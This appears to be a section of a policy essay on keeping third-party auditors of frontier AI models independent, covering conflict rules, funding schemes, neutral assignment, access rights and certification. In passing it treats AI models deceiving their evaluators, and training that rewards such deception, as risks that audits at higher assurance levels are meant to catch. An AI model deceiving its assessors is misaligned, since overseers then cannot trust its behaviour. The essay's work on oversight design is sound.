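### Rules for professional auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. If that period were one year, an engineer who left OpenAI would have to wait a year before auditing it, and an auditor who finished work there would have to wait a year before taking a job at the company. These rules would deal with the conflicts that the AEF-1 checklist misses, but the cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. A short ban on auditing a former employer, followed by several years of disclosure, seems a reasonable compromise.

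They don't think disclosure is enough, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is to limit how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client. The international code of ethics for accountants has a version of this. If one publicly important audit client, such as a listed company, supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees for two years in a row, another accountant must review the work. If this continues for five years, the firm normally has to resign.

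The same limit would be hard for specialist AI auditors to meet. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent of its revenue. Perhaps ten companies will need an audit under the Illinois law, so a specialist would have to audit most of them to comply. KPMG or Accenture could comply easily, but they are among the firms most likely to have other business with the AI companies. A revenue limit could therefore shift audits from small firms that depend on one client's fees to large firms that want to sell that client's products.

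Banning auditors from owning shares in AI companies is simpler and puts very little burden on honest auditors. Anthropic already includes such a ban in its criteria for evaluators. To cover cases like Goodfire, the ban would also have to stop AI companies from investing in auditors, including those that audit their competitors.

All these rules need someone to enforce them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. In 2023, the accounting board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in about 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. It picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But companies had already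 published accounts that relied on the flawed audits, and investors could not see the problem.

Desai (2026) also asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, a criticism of the White House Accord. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO certificate, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

An oversight body would take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published reviews of auditors' work. This would be useful, but if AI companies could choose which reviews to fund, they could reward reviewers who praise lenient auditors.

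The paper also has rules for the audit itself. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would automatically withdraw a finding once its main assumptions stopped being true, for example if the company removed a filter they had tested. Full reports would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, even if the public saw only a summary.

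Each audit would also state which of the four assurance levels it provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The level matters even if the auditor has no conflicts of interest. An auditor with no ties to Anthropic could do an honest level 1 audit and still miss a deception that a level 3 audit is designed to catch.

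### What the companies propose

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. As Constantin describes them, OpenAI wants assessors to examine its "safety cases", which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately, built from specific claims that can be tested against evidence. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

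These are good questions, and better defined than those in the White House Accord. OpenAI also includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors, so it accepts some of the rules its critics want. But it still chooses the assessors and expects them to divide the work by expertise. If only one assessor examines the tests for deception, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether another would have reached the same conclusion. This is partly why the Forum asks for differing viewpoints in its letter.

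The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's association, leaves companies even more discretion. It describes outside assessment as something companies can use "where appropriate" to support their internal teams. Companies need some discretion, because they release many small updates and there are too few evaluators to examine every one. But a company may most want to skip an assessment when it is in a hurry or expects bad news. The EU code of practice handles this better by requiring outside evaluation unless a company can justify an exemption.

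Companies can also give up some control by technical means. In 2026 Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with AVERI, the auditing organisation run by Miles Brundage. According to MINT Research, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a company from training its model on the test, which was one of the worries about OpenAI and FrontierMath. It also lets an evaluator use sensitive questions, such as how to attack a particular computer system, without showing them to the company. An evaluator could still have reasons to go easy on the company.

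### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Disclosure and cooling-off periods leave the company in charge of hiring. More ambitious proposals would take some of that control away:

| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | What it leaves | Main cost | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing one company's fees | The company may still choose the assessor | A levy, plus staff to run the fund | Companies, or legislators if they refuse |
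| Assignment by a neutral body | Lenient assessors getting more work | Friendships, donors and past jobs | Some poor matches between assessor and task | Companies and assessors, or legislators |
| Several assessors on one question | Reliance on one team that may be biased | Biases that all the teams share | Up to twice the price or more, and more people who know secrets | The company, unless a law requires it |
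| Public funding | Dependence on companies and donors | Dependence on access, and political pressure | Taxpayers' money | Legislators |
| Legal right of access | Fear of losing the next invitation | Fees, donors, friendships and job hopes | Security risks and lawsuits | Legislators |

Car safety has a good example of pooled funding. American insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys many of its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't choose the tester or supply a specially prepared car. Insurers benefit because safer cars lead to fewer claims. An AI fund would probably need money from the developers, and it couldn't buy unreleased models on the open market.

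A small levy could finance the fund. If the levy were 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, a company at the Illinois law's threshold of $500 million would pay $1 million, about the minimum cost of a level 2 assessment. Larger companies would pay more than their own assessments cost, and the fund could spend the difference on researchers whom no company would choose to hire.

A plan published in Tech Policy Press urges governments and companies to create trusted institutions before the first AI disaster. It is based on Germany's TÜV organisations, which began in the nineteenth century as associations that steam boiler owners set up to inspect their boilers. TÜV is a good precedent for starting early but a weaker one for independence, because manufacturers pay today's TÜV companies directly for much of their work. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of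 breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been using unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes combining pooled funding with neutral assignment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide who audits whom. An auditor that gave Meta a harsh report would then be as likely to get its next job as one that gave a favorable report. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly under a package that included random assignment and central payment.

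Assignment works less well when there are few assessors. Suppose four teams can judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but one recently employed someone from the company and another gets grants from one of the company's investors. Excluding both would leave the clearinghouse with two teams, and if one of those was busy, it would have to assign the other. It would therefore need to spend some of its money training new assessors.

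A larger problem is that the fee scheme is opt-in. A careful company might join to show customers it has nothing to hide, while the company most in need of an audit might stay out. Governments could encourage companies to join by buying AI only from participants, but a company with few government customers could ignore that incentive.

Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so private auditors should do the technical work under federal oversight. That argument partly counts against their own proposal, because a president who can pressure an agency might also pressure a federal clearinghouse. Giving the job to a non-profit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for their oversight body, could help a little. Drawing assessors by lot from a public list would help more, because outsiders could notice interference.

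Using several assessors is easier because it needs no new institution. If two teams each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But if they use the same tests, or both have friends at the company who reassure them, the chance that both miss it could stay close to 30 per cent. The second team should differ from the first in its methods, donors and social circle, even if that makes it slightly less expert.

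A second team could repeat a random sample of assessments. Redoing one in five would raise the total cost by roughly 20 per cent, rather than the 100 per cent needed to redo them all, and every assessor would still know that someone might check their work. The company would have to give the second team the same access, and the first team would have to keep good records.

Public funding would free assessors from relying on companies and donors, but legislators could cut the funding after an unwelcome report. Five-year grants are safer than yearly ones. It would also help if the money came from a department other than the one that promotes the AI industry.

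None of these arrangements will achieve much if the company can refuse to hand over evidence. EU law already gives the European Commission some powers to evaluate models, and draft rules from 2026 set out what those powers would mean in practice. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the draft because it covers model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. The institute argued that spelling this out would also make long court battles over access less likely.

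This right would be much stronger than OpenAI's promise of employee-like access, because OpenAI couldn't quietly narrow it later. But it belongs to the Commission, so METR or Transluce could benefit from it only if the Commission hired them as experts. A wider right would help more assessors but also create more opportunities to steal a model, so a government would have to check each assessor's security first.

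I expect neutral assignment backed by a legal right of access to help most, because together they address assessors' incentive to please a company so that it invites them back, which disclosure can't. Both require legislation, so companies that want to show good faith could start by paying into a fund for repeat assessments by teams they didn't choose.

### Training and certifying assessors

Independent assessors also need enough skill to recognise a bad test. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties, so an auditor might be qualified to examine a company's cybersecurity but not its tests for biological risks. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence external evaluators need, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose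 AI models*.

In *Going pro?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology considered whether AI assurance should become a profession, with training and certification. This could make assessors more independent as well as more skilled. If auditors could lose their licences for signing a misleading report, they would risk their careers by softening its conclusions for a client. The rule would also make it easier for them to refuse a client who asked them to do so.

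A multiple-choice exam for assessors on ISO standards would mostly test memory. A better exam might test whether candidates can find a hidden fault in a safety report, such as test questions that were also in the training data. The exam questions would need to change often, because a method for testing chatbots from 2024 may be of little use for testing agents that work for days.

Certification could also shut out civil-society groups. Suppose training and the exam cost $5,000 per person, with a new exam every two years. An accountancy network could easily certify 100 people, but a tenants' group with three staff probably wouldn't certify anyone. If regulators then listened only to certified assessors, they would hear less from the people who know how screening software affects tenants. Grants could cover the fees, but staff would still have to find time for the training and exams.

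People from civil-society groups should help write the exam. If only frontier companies and their evaluators wrote it, it might have many questions on rogue agents and none on disability discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

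It makes sense to require a certificate from anyone who signs a legally required audit or handles confidential model weights, but not from a journalist who asks a public chatbot about voting deadlines.
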